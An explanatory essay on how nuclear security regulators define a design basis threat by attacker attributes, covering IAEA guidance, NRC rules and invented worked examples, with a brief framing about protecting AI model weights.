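# The design basis threat: how nuclear security defines its attacker by attributes, and what AI weight security can take from it

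## What a design basis threat is

A design basis threat, or DBT, is a written description of the attacker that a nuclear facility must be able to defeat. It lists the attacker's attributes, such as numbers, weapons, tools and help from inside, and it comes before any decision about defenses, such as how thick the walls should be. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear sites, has had DBTs in its regulations since 1979, according to its public account of the rule. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body that issues guidance on nuclear security, advises its member states to consider a DBT wherever a successful attack would do the most harm.

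Security measures can be judged adequate only against a stated attacker. Suppose a store of nuclear material has a steel door that holds for twelve minutes against hand tools and forty seconds against explosives, and its guards arrive six minutes after an alarm. The door would hold off thieves with crowbars and drills until the guards came, but thieves with explosives would be through it more than five minutes too early. Whether the door is good enough depends on which thieves it is meant to stop, and the same is true of a second fence or a larger guard force. Until somebody states the attacker, neither the company that runs the store nor an inspector can show whether its security is sufficient. Arguments about the security budget then depend on how bad an attacker each side imagines.

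A company that trains a large AI model has to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model. Like a nuclear site, it can call its defences sufficient only against a particular kind of attacker.

### The definition and the two acts it covers

The standard definition of a design basis threat (DBT) comes from the glossary of the IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, a 2021 guide that replaced one from 2009. Under that definition, a DBT sets out the "attributes and characteristics" of insiders or outsiders who might attempt unauthorized removal or sabotage, and it is the yardstick for both designing and evaluating a site's protection system. The engineer who designs the system and the inspector who evaluates it therefore work from the same description of the attacker. The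 NRC's glossary entry, *Design-basis threat (DBT)*, is shorter and refers to the "type, composition, and capabilities of an adversary".

Unauthorized removal means theft or diversion of nuclear material. Sabotage need not involve taking anything. The treaty definition, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2005), covers any deliberate act against a nuclear facility, or against nuclear material in use, storage or transport, that could directly or indirectly endanger people or the environment through radiation.

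Theft and sabotage require different defences. A thief must reach the material and get out with it, so guards who arrive after the thief has broken through the door may still stop the theft at the fence. A saboteur only has to reach the target, and may not plan to leave. A six-minute response can therefore be adequate against theft but useless against sabotage, so the model DBT at the back of the IAEA guide has separate entries for the two.

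### Who writes it and who designs against it

The state and the operator (the organisation that runs the facility, called the licensee in US rules) divide the work. Under the IAEA scheme, the state first decides which of its own bodies does what. Intelligence services, police, the armed forces, ministries and computer security centres then pool what they know about people who might attack a nuclear site, discard the reports they do not find credible, and record the rest in a national threat assessment. The public body that the state has put in charge of the task, which the guide calls a competent authority, turns that assessment into a DBT. It should consider comments from other authorities and from affected parties, but it makes the final decision on the content.

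The regulator, which may be the same body, then issues the DBT to the operators concerned. Each operator works out with the regulator how such an attacker might proceed at its site. It then designs a defence, describes it in a security plan and, where national rules require it, submits the plan for approval. The regulator judges whether the design would work, and once it has approved the plan, the operator may run the facility.

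There are good reasons for the state, rather than the operators who must meet the DBT, to write it. Operators lack the state's intelligence, and because they pay for most of the defence, they have an interest in a DBT that assumes a weak attacker. They do know their plants better than the state does. Under the guide, they can advise on threats peculiar to their site and on how much a proposed DBT would cost, disrupt operations or reduce safety. Their advice on cost is useful but also self-interested, so it makes sense for the state to decide.

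The treaty text follows the same division. Under it, responsibility for the whole protection regime rests "entirely" with the state, and the state should ensure that licence holders have prime responsibility for implementing protection. The treaty also provides that the authority overseeing protection should be effectively independent of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. For attackers above a level set by the state, the state itself has prime responsibility, rather than the operator.

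### Neighbouring terms

A DBT is based on a threat assessment, which is intelligence work. The assessment describes the motivations, intentions and capabilities of all the credible attackers its writers can identify, and how far they trust their sources. The DBT is a regulatory decision about which of those attackers a given operator must be ready for. Those who write it leave out some credible attackers and adjust others for reasons unrelated to intelligence, including cost, public confidence and a wish for some margin against surprise.

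A representative threat statement is closer to a DBT. The IAEA's glossary defines the two in almost the same words, and only the purpose differs. A regulator uses a representative threat statement to write detailed rules for a whole class of material or facilities. Its development is usually less rigorous and may involve fewer organisations. The guide lists five tasks for producing a DBT and four for a representative threat statement, which leaves out the task of fitting the attacker to a specific facility or activity, with its location, layout and local threats.

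An attack scenario describes one way the DBT attacker could act at a particular site. It specifies a route, the time needed to get through each barrier and the probability of detection at each sensor. A single DBT yields many scenarios. Under the guide, these should cover all credible combinations of the attacker's properties, including insiders working with outsiders and a cyberattack combined with a physical one. If a regulator issued a scenario in place of a DBT, the operator could prepare for that one route and neglect others.

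Despite the similar name, a design basis accident is a concept from reactor safety engineering. It is a postulated accident, such as the break of a large coolant pipe, that the plant must withstand. Part of the case for a plant's safety rests on how unlikely certain failures are. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of two cooling pumps fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million times, and adding a third identical pump makes the loss of all of them a thousand times rarer. But an attacker who knows that the pumps share a room can disable them all with one explosive charge, and the likelihood of that attack does not depend on how often the pumps fail by chance.

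Safety engineers know that a fire or flood can also take out everything in a shared room. Unlike a fire or flood, an attacker looks for the room where the damage would be greatest, and moves on to the next weakest point when the operator strengthens that room. A design basis accident can therefore describe an event, whereas a DBT describes an actor without specifying the event.

For the store with the steel door, the entries might read as follows (all details are again invented).

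| Term | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Threat assessment | Three criminal groups in the region have robbed secure warehouses. One has about eight members and has used explosives. Police have little confidence in their information on another. |
| Design basis threat | Five armed outsiders with power tools and a small quantity of explosives; one insider who supplies information but takes no part. |
| Representative threat statement | A small group with power tools and some inside information, for all stores of this class in the country. |
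| Attack scenario | Five people cut the north fence at the evening shift change, whose time the insider has given them, and reach the steel door in ninety seconds. |
| Design basis accident | An electrical fire burns for an hour in the ventilation room while one of the two fans is out of service. |

### Three styles of regulation

Whether an operator ever sees a DBT depends on how its country regulates. In performance-based regulation, the state requires a defence that works against a stated attacker and lets the operator choose the measures. In prescriptive regulation, the regulator starts from a representative threat statement, imagines the attacks, decides which measures would stop them and publishes a list for operators to install. The IAEA guide describes the prescriptive regulator as working "without sharing threat information with the operators". Operators do not need that information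 to comply, since an inspector can check that a fence has the required height without considering which attacker it is meant to stop.

A DBT belongs with the performance-based style because operators can't act on an instruction to defeat the attacker until they know who the attacker is. The NRC describes its DBTs as performance-based requirements that let each licensee develop a defensive strategy for its own site, provided the site can defend against the stated attacker "with high assurance".

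The guide makes a fair case for this approach. An operator that knows which attacker to plan for can spend its money on its own site's weaknesses instead of buying every measure that a rule-writer thought right for the average site. The regulator gets a baseline for judging changes, and both sides know what the operator is responsible for. The guide also claims that a DBT "can provide greater assurance that the protection is sufficient". That seems right as long as someone competent judges the protection, because complying with a list of measures shows only that the operator installed them.

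Using a DBT takes skill and money. The regulator needs people who can write one and judge designs that differ from site to site, and the operator needs people who can think like an attacker. Not every country has enough of these people, and the guide accepts that this may influence the choice. It adds that a country which decides it needs the greater assurance should find the resources.

A country can ease many of these difficulties by mixing performance-based and prescriptive rules, which the guide calls the combined approach. It may use performance-based rules for sites where an attack could have the gravest consequences and prescriptive rules for the rest, or it may choose between them by type of attack. Both can also apply to the same kind of object. In the guide's example for the strongest class of radioactive sources, the regulator writes general rules from a representative threat statement,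 and an operator uses a DBT to protect one specific source.

### The legal footing

Binding international law does not appear to require a DBT. The main treaty is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which states amended in Vienna on 8 July 2005. The Government of Canada's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2016) gives 8 May 2016 as the date the amendment took effect for Canada. The amended convention contains twelve Fundamental Principles, none of which mentions a DBT. Principle G, on threat, says only that a state should base its physical protection on "the State's current evaluation of the threat". The parties must apply the principles "insofar as is reasonable and practicable", in the wording that the Centre for International Law reproduces, and the treaty does not cover military material. On a plain reading, a state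 could comply by assessing its threats carefully and then issuing only lists of required measures, such as fences and locks.

The DBT appears one level down, in the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011). Specialists usually call it INFCIRC/225/Revision 5, after its number in the agency's series of information circulars. It says that states should base their protection requirements on "the threat assessment or design basis threat", so a DBT is one of two options. The 2021 guide is one level below the recommendations and gives advice on how to carry them out. None of this guidance binds states. By the agency's convention, "should" signals an international consensus that states need to take the measure or an equivalent one.

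Recommendations can still gain legal force through bilateral agreements and export regulations. *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*, a paper that predates Revision 5, cites bilateral safeguards agreements that prescribe INFCIRC/225 as the standard for nuclear material supplied under them. US export regulations, as published by FindLaw, require physical security in recipient countries to be at least comparable to the recommendations in Revision 5. A country that wants American nuclear exports must therefore meet a standard that is otherwise voluntary. This doesn't necessarily require the country to write a DBT, because Revision 5 leaves that choice open.

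Revision 5 is due for replacement. *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026), a paper by the non-governmental Nuclear Threat Initiative, described the revision under way in February 2026 as the first in more than a decade. It urged the drafters to state clearly what physical protection should achieve and to leave detailed methods to the lower-level guides, which the IAEA can update faster.

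### Where the IAEA asks for one

The IAEA guide says that states should consider basing their requirements on a DBT for two cases in particular, the unauthorized removal of Category 1 nuclear material and sabotage that could cause high radiological consequences. It extends this recommendation to any other case in which a state judges that a malicious act would have severe consequences. "Should consider" is weak wording even for IAEA guidance. Category 1 is the top grade in the international classification of nuclear material and includes kilogram quantities of separated plutonium. (Radioactive sources, such as those in hospital equipment, have a separate scale that also begins with a Category 1.) Each state defines what counts as an unacceptable radiological consequence.

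Lower-consequence targets can also qualify for a DBT in three situations: the threat assessment has found somebody with a known intention to attack, it has found somebody highly capable whose intentions are unknown, or it is too uncertain because the data are thin or the sources doubtful. A regulator that knows little about who might attack a research reactor can still decide which attacker the reactor must withstand, and the operator can start designing against that attacker while the intelligence services gather more information.

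## Defining the adversary by attributes instead of by type

Under the IAEA's 2021 guide, a DBT describes attackers by their attributes. If it named only a type of attacker, such as terrorists or organised criminals, operators would not know what to build, because a terrorist group might be two people with knives or twenty with explosives. The DBT uses names such as "terrorists" only as shorthand for a description already written out.

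### The twenty attributes

The IAEA wants analysts to consider at least twenty attributes for each threat in the national assessment, although they may lack data on some. The guide presents the attributes as a single list, which divides fairly naturally into five groups.

Four of the attributes describe what attackers want and how committed they are. Their motivation may be political, financial, ideological or personal, and a personal motive can come from a grievance or from coercion. Intention is the specific act they plan, so a group with a political motive might intend to sabotage a reactor or to steal material or sensitive information. Dedication covers how much risk they will accept, including risk to their own lives. Persistence matters because some attackers plan in several stages over a long period, so an operator that has stopped one attempt may face another.

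Number, funding and support structures describe the size of the effort. The number includes people who coordinate and supply the attack as well as those who carry it out, so a group of eight might send only five to the site. Analysts should also ask how the group gets its money, and whether it has local sympathisers or an organisation that can house and transport its members.

The entries for equipment cover weapons, explosives, tools and transport. For explosives, the guide lists the type and quantity, whether the attackers buy or improvise them, and how sophisticated the trigger is. Tools include hand tools, thermal cutting equipment and radios. Transport covers the number of vehicles and whether they travel by land, sea or air. Engineers can use these entries almost directly, for example to decide how thick a wall must be or how far from a building vehicles must stop.

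Another five attributes concern skill and method. Tactics may rely on stealth, deception, force, reconnaissance or social engineering (tricking staff into giving away access or information). Planning skills include the ability to stage a diversion or coordinate several small groups. Practical skills include engineering, military experience and the use of explosives. Computer skills are listed separately and include, for example, knowledge of industrial control systems and the ability to make an attack look like somebody else's work. Demonstrated capabilities are what the attackers have done in earlier incidents.

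The remaining four attributes are the attackers' likely physical and digital routes into the facility; what they know about its layout, procedures and suppliers; any influence they have over its operations or staff; and their chances of using insiders.

The guide's predecessor, the IAEA's *Development, Use and Maintenance of the Design Basis Threat* (2009), listed fifteen attributes. The 2021 version added persistence, demonstrated capabilities, modes of access, influence over operations or personnel, and planning skills. These additions describe how attackers prepare, get in and keep going, which a list of weapons and tools largely misses.

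### Screening the attackers

The competent authority turns the threat assessment into a DBT in five tasks. It screens the attackers in the assessment, collates the attributes of those that remain, adjusts these attributes for policy, tailors them to a facility and finalises the text.

To screen attackers, the authority first identifies the targets where an attack could have radiological consequences that the state has defined as unacceptable. It then asks whether each attacker in the assessment could carry out such an attack, and whether they might want to. It may immediately exclude anyone who plainly could not. In 2009, the IAEA expected that only attackers with the lowest capabilities would be excluded at this point.

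When the authority judges what attackers can do, it must not take into account the security that a site already has. Suppose a gang usually rams gates with a lorry, and the store with the steel door has a row of concrete blocks across its approach road. If the authority left lorries out of the DBT because of the blocks, nothing in the DBT would require the operator to keep them. The operator could remove them to make deliveries easier and still comply, but the store would then be vulnerable to the gang. The IAEA gives this reason in a footnote, where it calls the assumption "deliberately conservative". The rule also prevents a circular argument, because a DBT is used to find out whether a site's defences are good enough and so can't be based on the assumption that they are.

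The authority then considers motive. It may drop an attacker who seems to have neither the motivation nor the intention to cause the harm in question, but the guide recommends caution if that attacker is highly capable. The authority should check whether the attacker's perceived motivation is consistent with the consequences of such an attack, and whether the data on motive are reliable enough.

Suppose an assessment includes a large protest movement with engineers among its members, and a separatist army that has sixty trained fighters and has never mentioned nuclear sites. The protesters campaign against radioactive pollution, so a release of radiation would defeat their purpose, and years of public statements support that reading. The authority could reasonably leave them out of the DBT for sabotage. The separatists' silence is much weaker evidence that they won't attack. They may be keeping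 a plan secret, or the intelligence services may have missed it. Their leaders may also change their minds, which can happen in a week, far less than the years it takes to build such a force.

Because intelligence is limited and threats change, the IAEA warns that a defence designed only for currently known threats might fail against future ones. In the 2009 version of its guide, the test for excluding an attacker was whether the attacker's motivation was "completely inconsistent" with the consequences. The 2021 version drops "completely", which on paper makes it a little easier to leave out a capable attacker. Under both versions, the authority should document its reasons for every exclusion and reconsider if new information undermines them.

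### Collating what remains

The authority next sorts the remaining attackers into types and writes a credible description of each. It may call a type "terrorists", "criminals" or "extremists" for ease of reference, but the attributes have to define the type. The guide gives no reason for this rule. *Categorizing Threat* (Duggan, Thomas and colleagues, 2007), a report from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, argues that media statements and personal opinions attach assumptions to the names of organisations, and that these get in the way of an objective comparison. A reader may assume, for instance, that "criminals" will run when the guards appear, but does not have to guess if the description has an entry for willingness to kill.

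Labels can be useful as shorthand for a set of attributes. Intel (2007) built a library of 22 kinds of attacker for its security staff and defined each by a unique combination of eight attributes. Staff could use a short name in conversation and look up the attributes it stood for.

When the authority combines the attributes of several attackers into one type, it must choose attributes that could realistically occur together. It should not take the largest number of people from one group, the best weapons from another and the best-placed insider from a third. The IAEA explained in 2009 that such a sum may describe an unrealistic attacker, and that some of the worst characteristics may even be incompatible. A group small enough to escape police notice, for example, is too small to storm a guarded gate. Similarly, Duggan and colleagues point out that a group with money may buy knowledge or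 access from outsiders, but dealing with them makes the group easier to detect.

There is some evidence that real attackers have weak points. In the 1970s the NRC commissioned a study of people who might attack nuclear sites. Mullen's *Generic Adversary Characteristics and the Potential Threat to Licensed Nuclear Activities* explains that attacks on nuclear facilities had been so rare that the researchers studied comparable crimes elsewhere. They used more than 650 documents and interviews with criminologists, psychiatrists and federal experts to profile six kinds of adversary: terrorists, sophisticated criminals, extremist protesters, disoriented people, disgruntled employees and miscellaneous criminals. The 1979 summary report, *Generic adversary characteristics*, concluded that no group or individual was strong in every characteristic.

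That finding supports the IAEA's rule, but only as a general pattern. Mullen cautioned that the profiles showed what was common in the crimes under review, not the most that such groups could do. A cautious regulator might still prefer to combine the extremes into one attacker. The objection is mainly practical, since operators would spend heavily on defending against an attacker who does not exist. The 2009 guide also allows more than one description, so the authority can describe a large armed group and a small, well-connected one separately and require a defence against both.

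Policy adjustment may then raise or lower the attributes, for example to allow for uncertainty or cost. Tailoring fits them to a particular facility or activity. For a store beside a river, they may need to include arrival by boat, while for a shipment of material they must include knowledge of its route and stops. The authority then finalises the text. The three phases in the 2009 guide ended with policy adjustment, so tailoring became a separate task only in 2021.

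### Two groups with one label

The invented threat assessment for the store with the steel door listed three criminal groups. One had about eight members and had used explosives. Suppose another consists of two burglars who bribe staff to help them get into warehouses. A police report would call both groups criminals, and both want to steal.

The appendix to the IAEA guide contains a model DBT, a form with 21 rows for the authority to fill in. Its two columns are headed "Armed" and "Unarmed", so even the layout sorts attackers by an attribute. The table below shows the form filled in with invented values for the two groups, before any adjustment for policy.

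| Row in the model DBT | Armed (the robbers) | Unarmed (the burglars) |
|---|---|---|
| **Action** | | |
| Theft | Yes | Yes |
| Sabotage | No | No |
| **Common attributes** | | |
| Number | 8 | 2 |
| Level of funding | High | Low |
| Insider support | Passive, non-violent | Active, non-violent |
| Tactics | Force | Stealth |
| Planning skills | Knowledge of the layout; able to plan a diversion | Knowledge of the layout |
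| **Physical attributes** | | |
| Willingness to kill | Yes | No |
| Willingness to die | No | No |
| Pathway | Road | Road |
| Type of weapons | Automatic weapons, side arms | Not applicable |
| Explosive | Commercial, 4 kg | Not applicable |
| Tools | Power tools | Hand tools |
| Technical skills | Explosive breaching | Operating facility equipment |
| Contributing insider | Material handler | Maintenance technician |
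| **Cyber attributes** | | |
| Software tools | Standard | Standard |
| Expertise | Social engineering | Knowledge of the alarm system |
| Hardware tools | Mobile phone | Computer, connection to cables |
| Ability to influence the supply chain | No | No |
| Persistence | Repeated attacks | Long term |
| Contributing insider | None | Administrator of the alarm system |

The robbers set off a sensor at the fence, reach the steel door in 90 seconds and blow it open in 40. If they need two minutes to collect the material and another 90 seconds to get back to the fence, they leave 5 minutes and 40 seconds after the alarm, 20 seconds before the guards arrive. An inner grille that held for three minutes against explosives would keep them on the site until 8 minutes and 40 seconds, and the guards would find them still inside the store. The site would also need enough armed guards to stop eight people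 with automatic weapons.

The burglars have only hand tools, so the door holds them for twelve minutes and the whole theft takes seventeen. With a working alarm, the guards would reach them while the door was still shut. But the burglars' accomplice maintains the alarm system and has switched the sensors off. If a patrol passes only every two hours, the burglars have plenty of time, even if the new grille adds an hour. *PPS Design* (2025), a set of training slides from the US National Nuclear Security Administration, lists "delay after detection" as a design principle. A barrier gives guards time to respond only once somebody knows that an attack has begun.

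To stop the burglars, the operator could require a second person to be present whenever anyone works on the alarms, and have a separate control room receive a signal when a sensor goes off. The old door would then be good enough. These measures would not slow the robbers, because they never interfered with the alarms. An operator told only to defend against criminals could buy the grille and hire the guards, and still lose its material to the two burglars with crowbars.

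### The case for attributes

The argument for describing attackers by their attributes depends on three claims: designers build defences against capabilities, attackers in the same category can have very different capabilities, and capabilities spread from one category to another. If all three are true, a designer can learn little about what to build from the name of a category, and that information goes out of date as capabilities spread.

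How well a defence works depends on what the attacker can do. A steel door holds for forty seconds against explosives whether a robber or a revolutionary sets them off. The IAEA therefore advised operators in 2009 to design their detection methods, delay measures and response make-up to fit the attributes in the DBT.

Deterrence is an exception, because it works on motive. Mullen reported that most of the adversaries in the NRC's study avoided risk, and that physical danger seemed to have some deterrent effect on all of them except the psychotic. Visible guards may therefore deter attackers they could not have defeated. The claim still holds for defences that must work after somebody has decided to attack, and a DBT is mainly for designing and testing those.

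The word "vandal" could describe attackers with very different abilities, as examples from Duggan and colleagues show. In 2002 Joseph Konopka, who called himself "Dr. Chaos", pleaded guilty to six federal felonies in the United States. He had recruited followers through an online chat room, and his group was believed to have vandalised power substations, damaged communications equipment and lit chemicals under gas pipes, at a cost of $2.5 million to $3 million. In rural West Virginia, an electricity company reported that people felled trees onto its power lines near Halloween each year. Duggan and colleagues credit an attacker like Konopka with medium knowledge of both computer and physical systems, and the people who fell the trees with low knowledge of both, so a utility that had prepared only for the second group would not have been ready for Konopka.

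Duggan and colleagues' account of the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia shows how capabilities can spread. Attackers flooded the websites of ministries, banks, newspapers and political parties with traffic. Many of the attacks came from ordinary computers, partly because somebody had anonymously posted instructions on Russian-language websites, which let people who had never organised an attack join one. This is good evidence that the ability to carry out a simple computer attack can spread, but it doesn't show that skill with explosives spreads as easily. They list the wider trend, that technology will raise both cyber and physical skills throughout society, as an assumption, not a finding.

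Whether or not these claims hold, attributes also let analysts share threat information without exposing its source. Much of the detailed information about the most dangerous groups is secret, and the companies that run power grids mostly lack access to it. Duggan and colleagues therefore designed a matrix of eight threat levels. An intelligence analyst can match a secret group to a level and tell a company to prepare for that level, so the company learns what the attacker can do without learning the group's name. Sandia made a similar change in its red-team work, in which staff play the attacker to test a system. Its older models used names such as hackers, cyber terrorists and organised crime. The newer ones used levels based on capability and resources, according to Sandia's *Red Team Metrics* (2008).

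### Objections

Critics could reply that motive still matters after an attack has begun. A thief who wants to sell what he steals will probably give up when escape becomes impossible, while somebody who is ready to die may carry on. Mullen suggested that planners might be wrong to base their defences on a set number of attackers, since motivation and dedication seemed to influence success at least as much as group size. A DBT that listed only people and equipment would not account for that influence.

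The IAEA's list does not have that fault, because it includes dedication and persistence alongside weapons and tools. Duggan and colleagues likewise score attackers on both commitment (intensity, stealth and the time they can spend on preparation) and resources (technical personnel, knowledge and access). The model DBT has no row for motivation, but it has rows for willingness to kill, willingness to die and persistence. It thus accounts for motive through its effects on behaviour, which guards have to deal with. The form loses some detail, because "Willingness to die: no" covers both a thief who flees at the first siren and one who will accept a serious risk of being shot.

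The objection that the method starts from known actors is harder to answer. During screening, the authority works through a list of attackers whom the intelligence services have identified. The finished DBT doesn't name these attackers, but they shaped its contents. If the services have overlooked a group that uses drones, the later tasks may not put drones into the DBT either. Sandia's *A Threat Analysis Framework as Applied to Critical Infrastructures* (Duggan and Michalski, 2007) also depends on known actors. Its five elements of a full threat analysis include identifying an adversary and discovering intent, alongside the generic profiles.

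To reduce the problem, the IAEA advises analysts to consider credible capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated, and it lets the authority add attributes as a precaution where there is little or no current intelligence. A regulator could also start from a ready-made scale like Sandia's matrix, whose levels were fixed without first deciding who belonged at each. But somebody still has to know something about the actual attackers to choose sensibly which of the eight levels a utility should prepare for. Attributes are therefore more useful for recording a judgment about attackers than for replacing the intelligence behind it.

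A completed list can also look more exact than the evidence allows. Once an official types "8" into the model DBT's space for a number, an uncertain police estimate looks like a measurement. Sandia's matrix has the same weakness. Duggan and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on professional judgment rather than quantitative data, and some of their judgments are questionable. They state that groups with more technical personnel will necessarily have greater knowledge, but in their matrix a level 7 group has tens of technical staff and little knowledge, while a level 6 attacker has only one or a few technical staff and medium knowledge. They also assume that one or a few attackers are unlikely to sacrifice themselves, which would be risky to assume about a saboteur.

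An operator still needs a number, because it cannot decide how many guards to hire against "several" attackers. The authority should treat the figure as a decision about how much to prepare for, and record how weak the evidence was. The operator can then check whether its defence would collapse against one attacker more than the figure. Defining the adversary by type would not remove the uncertainty, since anyone designing a defence against "terrorists" must still assume some number of them, and two operators could assume very different numbers.

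## How national regulators write the threat down

In the United States, the NRC publishes part of its design basis threat as a regulation and keeps the rest secret. The public part is section 73.1 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.1). It contains one DBT for radiological sabotage and another for theft or diversion of plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233, the materials that could be used to make a nuclear weapon.

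Each DBT in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope*, as it stood in July 2026, lists an assault from outside, an internal threat, a land vehicle bomb, a waterborne vehicle bomb and a cyber attack. The word "and" joins the five entries, so an operator has to be ready for all of them.

### The attackers from outside

The outside attackers may use open violence, stealth or deception, including diversions. They must be able to attack in each of four ways:

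- as a single group through one entry point;
- as several groups through several entry points;
- as one or more groups together with one or more individuals, through several entry points;
- as individuals, each through a separate entry point.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that six attackers face a site with two gates and eight guards. Eight guards near the north gate can probably stop six people who come through it together. But three attackers could keep the guards busy there while the other three enter from the south. If the six cut the fence in six different places, guards at the gates may not meet any of them. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the notice that introduced the current wording, a security plan that can defeat only one of the four kinds of attack does not comply.

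The NRC spelled out the four ways after an argument over the word "or". Its draft had described attackers "capable of operating as one or more teams". Critics, citing a 2005 decision by the NRC's licensing board, argued that this wording let an operator choose whether to prepare for one team or several. One critic wanted operators to prepare for as many teams of two or more as the attackers could form. The NRC did not concede that its draft was ambiguous, but it replaced the phrase. It also pointed out that splitting up does not always help attackers, who may do better by concentrating on one weak point.

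The attackers are well trained, with military skills, and "willing to kill or be killed". They also know enough about the site to identify the equipment or location they need. An operator therefore can't assume they will surrender when the guards open fire or lose time searching for the right building.

The attackers' weapons include hand-held automatic weapons with silencers and long-range accuracy. They can carry explosives to force their way in or to destroy a reactor, a container or parts of the security system. They may also carry incapacitating agents, so the NRC requires armed responders to have gas masks.

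Until 2007, the NRC's rule covered weapons "up to and including" automatic ones, which made automatic weapons the upper limit. The wording is now just "including", so automatic weapons are only an example, and the NRC may expect operators to defend against something heavier.

### Vehicles, insiders and computers

Under the rule, attackers may use vehicles to bring themselves and their equipment by land or water, and they may time a vehicle bomb to support the assault. The combination is harder to defend against than either attack alone, because even if a barrier keeps a truck bomb far enough away to save the building, the blast could still injure guards and open the fence just as the other attackers arrive. The rule does not include an attack from the air, which the NRC regards as a matter for other federal agencies.

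Insiders appear once as active or passive helpers of the outside attackers, and again in a separate entry that reads only "An internal threat".

The entry for computers, "A cyber attack", is just as short. In its 2007 notice, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained this as the ability to exploit weaknesses in a site's computers and communications to change or destroy data and code, deny access to systems, or stop the equipment that the computers control. This explanation covers what an attack might do, but not the attackers' skill, money or patience. The IAEA's model DBT has separate rows for such attributes.

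A separate section of the regulations, 73.54, covers computer protection. The version proposed in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would require operators to protect their systems against cyberattacks "up to and including the design basis threat as described in § 73.1". But section 73.1 describes the cyber threat only as "A cyber attack", with no detail about the attacker's capabilities.

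### Theft and sabotage in almost the same words

The public texts of the two American DBTs, one for sabotage and one for theft, are almost identical, even though the two threats call for different defences. The only substantive difference is that vehicles in the sabotage version bring people and equipment "to the proximity of vital areas", the parts of a plant with equipment whose destruction could endanger the public. The theft version omits that phrase, probably because thieves also need a vehicle to get away. It still includes explosives for destroying a reactor, although thieves would have little reason to destroy one.

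The NRC confirms that the two DBTs have the same legal requirements. Its guidance on how to apply them differs, and the NRC treats those differences as classified.

Before 2007, the public text showed more of the difference between thieves and saboteurs. The theft version included a conspiracy between insiders who might bring false documents or substitute material, presumably to hide what they had taken. The NRC thus expected some thieves to rely on concealment, and an operator facing them needs careful accounting of its material as well as guards and fences. The current text mentions stealth and deception, but in the same general terms for thieves and saboteurs.

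### Who has to meet it

The DBTs in Section 73.1 apply only "where referenced in ensuing sections", so an operator has to check the section for its own kind of site to learn whether it must defend against one, both or neither.

A plant that makes or processes nuclear fuel is a Category I fuel cycle facility if it holds at least a "formula quantity" of nuclear material. The regulations set this at 5,000 grams, counting each gram of plutonium or uranium-233 as 2.5 grams and each gram of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as one, so two kilograms of plutonium are enough.

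The table combines the exemptions in the Code of Federal Regulations with the NRC's account of which sites each DBT covers.

| Licensee | Sabotage DBT | Theft DBT | Exemptions from single elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | Yes | No | None |
| Category I fuel cycle facilities | Yes | Yes | None |
| Other licensees under section 73.20, which covers reprocessing plants and the holding or shipping of formula quantities | Yes | Yes | Land and waterborne vehicle bombs; for sabotage, also vehicles used as transport |
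| Spent-fuel stores under a general licence | Yes | No | Waterborne vehicle bomb |
| Spent-fuel stores under a specific licence | No | No | Not applicable |
| Research and test reactors | No | No | Not applicable |

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires a DBT for one kind of spent-fuel store but not for another. The operator of a power reactor may store its used fuel under a general licence that comes with the reactor licence, and must defend that store against a DBT. Other stores need a specific licence of their own, which does not carry this requirement. One commenter asked the NRC why it should treat nearly identical fuel in identical casks differently. The NRC acknowledged the difference but replied that both kinds of store had equivalent protection, partly because of a 2002 security order. If that is right, the DBT made little practical difference at these stores. The 2026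 proposal would let general-licence stores outside a power reactor's protected area choose rules that do not require defence against a DBT.

Research reactors are a more serious case, because some have held Category I quantities of highly enriched uranium. Two commenters argued that these reactors should have the same protection against theft as any other site with that much material. The NRC disagreed, saying that most research reactors had limited amounts, in a form that was hard to disperse or handle, and that its rules already required access control, observation and alarms.

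This does not fully answer the commenters, who were concerned about the reactors that had large amounts. The IAEA guide also says states should consider a DBT for theft of Category 1 material. The plan to replace the fuel gave the NRC a better argument. By 2007, every research reactor still licensed to use highly enriched uranium was either scheduled to convert to low-enriched fuel or had plans to. Once a reactor has converted and the old fuel is gone, nothing left there would justify a theft DBT.

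The NRC also considers how hard the material would be to steal. In 2005 it allowed the Catawba power plant to test four fuel assemblies that contained plutonium. They held enough plutonium for the theft DBT to apply, which it normally does not at power reactors. But each assembly was more than 12 feet long and weighed about 1,500 pounds, and plutonium made up less than 6 percent of the fuel by weight. Thieves would have needed a large quantity of fuel and an elaborate process to extract enough for a weapon. The NRC therefore exempted the plant from several of the usual protections against theft.

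The NRC gives all sites of the same class the same DBT. One commenter wanted a separate DBT for each facility because locations and surrounding populations differ. The NRC refused and said that operators should deal with local conditions in their security plans. Omitting the IAEA's tailoring task makes the American approach simpler to administer and gives operators less chance to bargain for a weaker attacker. It also means that the DBT includes a waterborne bomb even for a reactor far from navigable water, though the operator can presumably rule that out briefly in its security plan.

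### The part the public cannot read

The NRC specifies the number of attackers and the amount of explosive in a vehicle bomb in adversary characteristics documents, not in the rule itself. The documents also specify weapons and ammunition. Two regulatory guides explain how to apply these documents. The guide on sabotage contains Safeguards Information, which is protected but not classified, while the guide on theft is classified. To read any of these documents, a person must qualify for access and need the information for their work.

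This arrangement lets the NRC change the details quickly. It reviews the threat periodically with intelligence and law enforcement agencies, and it can revise the secret documents without amending the regulation, as long as the new details still fit the public wording. Suppose the documents specify five attackers and the NRC decides that seven would be more realistic (both numbers are invented). The public rule mentions only "an adversary force", which covers either number. If the rule set a maximum of six, the NRC would have to propose a new rule and invite comments before requiring operators to prepare for seven.

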